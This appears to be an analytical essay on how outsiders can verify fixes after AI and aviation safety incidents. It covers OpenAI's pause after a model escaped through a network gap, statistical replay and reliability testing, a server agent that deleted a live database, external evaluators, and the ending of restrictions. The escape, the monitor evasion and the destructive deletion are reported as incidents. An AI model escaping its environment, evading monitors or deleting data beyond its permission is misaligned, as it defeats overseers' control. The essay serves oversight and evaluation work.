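When OpenAI announced the pause, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart quickly. To tell which OpenAI did, an outsider would want to know whether it found the cause, whether the fix prevents the original event from happening again, whether anyone looked for similar failures, and whether someone independent checked the work.

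The September escape had at least two causes. The network had a gap, and the model looked for one when it got stuck. Closing the gap and banning internet access address the first cause. Abandoning the model and starting a new run responds to the second, but tests of the new model are needed to show whether that worked.

A *replay* tests the repair by putting the system back in the situation where the original event happened, with the repair in place. This is possible only if the company kept the model's weights and the environment it ran in, as NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier work sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones had, and the company judged every action they missed to be of low severity.

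Engineers can replay the agent's recorded commands against a new fixed-code check, which gives the same result every time and shows whether the check blocks them. They can also run the model again, but it may do something different. Before its repair, the server agent deleted the database in 3 percent of sandbox runs. If the repair had no effect, the agent would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a deletion, so 100 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the repair did something. Showing that it cut the deletion rate to a tenth would take about 1,000 clean runs.

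Even a perfect replay of the incident is weak evidence that the repair works, because the engineers designed the repair with that incident in mind. If the agent deleted a live database called "customers-old", a check that protects every name containing "old" will pass the replay, but the agent can still delete "customers-2019". A better test uses failures the engineers have not seen. One team could collect 60 variations on the incident, with different names, tools and servers, and keep them from the team that writes the repair. If the repair stops all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of failures of that kind, though it may still miss other kinds.

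### Starting the count again

Engineers who find a fault in safety-critical software during a test normally have to fix it, and a common proposal is to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the whole test. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99 percent confidence, the program needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (1997) showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* that repeating the whole test is not always the cautious choice. It gives the program no credit for its successes before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself, which is evidence that the program may be less reliable than previously thought.

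The assessor could instead count the failure, which amounts to assuming that the repair achieved nothing. A program with failure rate *p* fails at most once in *n* demands with a probability of about

e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*).

This falls to 1 percent when *np* is about 6.64. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the program therefore needs about 6,640 demands in total with no second failure.

Which rule is stricter depends on when the program failed. If it failed on its 100th demand, the rule that counts the failure requires 6,540 more demands, compared with 4,600 for a fresh start. If it failed on its 4,500th, counting the failure requires only 2,140 more, so the fresh start is stricter. A cautious assessor can require both 4,600 demands without a failure since the repair and no more than one failure in 6,640 demands overall.

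The server agent failed after 200,000 tasks, which is early by the standard for full permissions. Restarting the count would require 1.2 million tasks without a failure to reach 95 percent confidence. If the deletion stays in the record, the agent needs about 1.9 million tasks in total, and the remaining 1.7 million would take more than four and a half years. If the agent had been limited to reversible actions, one error in about 1,900 tasks would have been good enough.

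Repeated tests also give a bad system more chances to pass. A program whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 1 percent chance of passing the 4,600-demand test. If its developer tests it up to 20 times, with repairs between tests that don't lower the failure rate, the program has an 18 percent chance of passing. A developer should therefore report the tests its system failed along with the one it passed.

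### When earlier tests still count

A company can sometimes keep much of its old evidence if the repair is code that follows fixed rules. Suppose the server company adds a check that refuses certain deletions and does nothing else. Its engineers can run the log of 200,000 tasks through the check. If the check would have refused a command in only 40 tasks, the other 199,960 would have gone the same way and still count as evidence. The engineers have to test the 40 again, partly because an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to delete the database.

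Retraining can change behaviours unrelated to the repair, so a retrained model usually has to be tested again from the start. The old version's log may still give the company some initial confidence in the new one, but it can't replace a new test. OpenAI accepted this drawback when it abandoned the September model, since tests of that model are weak evidence about its replacement.

Evidence can also lose its value when a system moves to a new setting. For example, a sandbox that worked throughout training does not protect a customer who runs the model on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as models gain access to more in deployment. The company requires a safety review before each new stage.

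### The 737 MAX and Waymo's school-bus recall

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Investigators had long since identified the flight-control software MCAS as a cause of both crashes. Boeing's new version of MCAS compares two sensors instead of relying on one, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA also required separated wiring, new emergency procedures and simulator training for pilots. Airlines had to test the sensors on every aircraft and fly it once without passengers before using it again.

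As part of the search for similar failures, FAA pilots used a simulator in June 2019 to test what would happen if a microprocessor in the flight-control computer failed. The fault could push the nose down even when the sensors were working, and the pilots had trouble recovering quickly enough. Replaying the crashes might not have revealed this problem. Boeing changed the system so that the two flight-control computers check each other. Authorities from Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the new pilot procedures, and the European regulator did its own review before clearing the aircraft in January 2021.

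Waymo's driverless taxis stayed on the road while the company fixed their software. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases between August and 20 November 2025 in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus. Five came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software to deal with the problem. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update it had already finished installing on 17 November. The district reported more violations after that date, and the total had passed 20 by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

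The first 19 violations came at a rate of about one and a half a week. At that rate, the taxis would have had about a one in four chance of going a week without a violation even if the repair had done nothing. To show that it had cut the rate by 90%, Waymo would have needed about 21 weeks without one. The district could tell that the repair had failed without relying on Waymo's account, because cameras on its buses record passing cars.

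None of these violations injured anyone, so it was reasonable to require less of Waymo than of Boeing before letting it continue. But the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, which would have been much less disruptive than grounding the fleet, and Waymo declined. After the first repair failed, there was enough evidence to justify that limit.

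### Evaluators inside OpenAI

AI developers have nothing like the bus cameras, so an outsider who wants to check a repair needs access to the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for *embedded evaluations*, in which outsiders work with a developer's internal models, data and staff. thezvi describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it.
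- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

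Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including what it finds about the tests of those models. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model escaped in September and another ran most of the agents in the July attack.

Sam Altman had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and that the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the terms a retreat from the pledge. METR had asked to examine internal incidents, which would have been the most useful access for judging a repair, but OpenAI acknowledges agreeing to a narrower scope. The terms appear to give the evaluators no say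 in when a pause ends.

### Who decides that a restriction ends

Opponents often object that restrictions outlast the reasons for them. For example, the US rule that kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport dates from 1953, when piston engines failed fairly often. The FAA first approved flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, more than 25 years after American airlines began flying jets. An official who lifts a limit may get the blame for the next accident, while hardly anyone notices the work that the limit prevents. A restriction can also block the evidence that would justify lifting it, since a grounded fleet builds up no flying hours and an agent that needs approval to act builds up no record of unsupervised work.

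AI developers in 2026 gave more reason for the opposite worry, that they resume work without outside confirmation that it is safe. OpenAI decided when its pause would begin, what would end it and whether it had met that condition, and it didn't tell the public until about three weeks after restarting. OpenAI says that its internal safety group "may" review its decisions on whether each stage has sufficient protections. A company with enormous computing power can test a network much faster than Boeing can redesign an aircraft, so an 11-day pause isn't suspicious in itself, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether OpenAI had rushed the repair.

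Both problems are easier to manage if the company decides, when it imposes a restriction, how that restriction will end. A limit that rests on suspicion and causes little disruption can have an expiry date. The server company might withdraw a permission for 30 days, after which the agent gets it back unless someone has found a cause or measured a rate that justifies keeping the limit. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to extend the limit. When an important safeguard has failed, the developer should have to show that the repair works, and someone independent should check it, before the restriction ends.

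The safety case can help by identifying what the developer has to prove again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI published the main assumptions for each restart, outsiders could at least see which ones it had tested.

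A company can also lift a restriction in stages. It could restore the server agent's permission to delete databases on ten unimportant machines, holding each deletion for 24 hours, before restoring it elsewhere. OpenAI did something similar when it resumed training but kept internet access blocked.

OpenAI's internet ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. OpenAI could therefore keep the ban for years or lift it next week without breaking its word. A clearer condition might be that its strongest models make 3,000 varied attempts to escape or evade the monitors in a realistic copy of the connected system, and none succeeds. If the attempts were independent, that would put the success rate below about one in 1,000. OpenAI would have to repeat the test for each stronger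 model.
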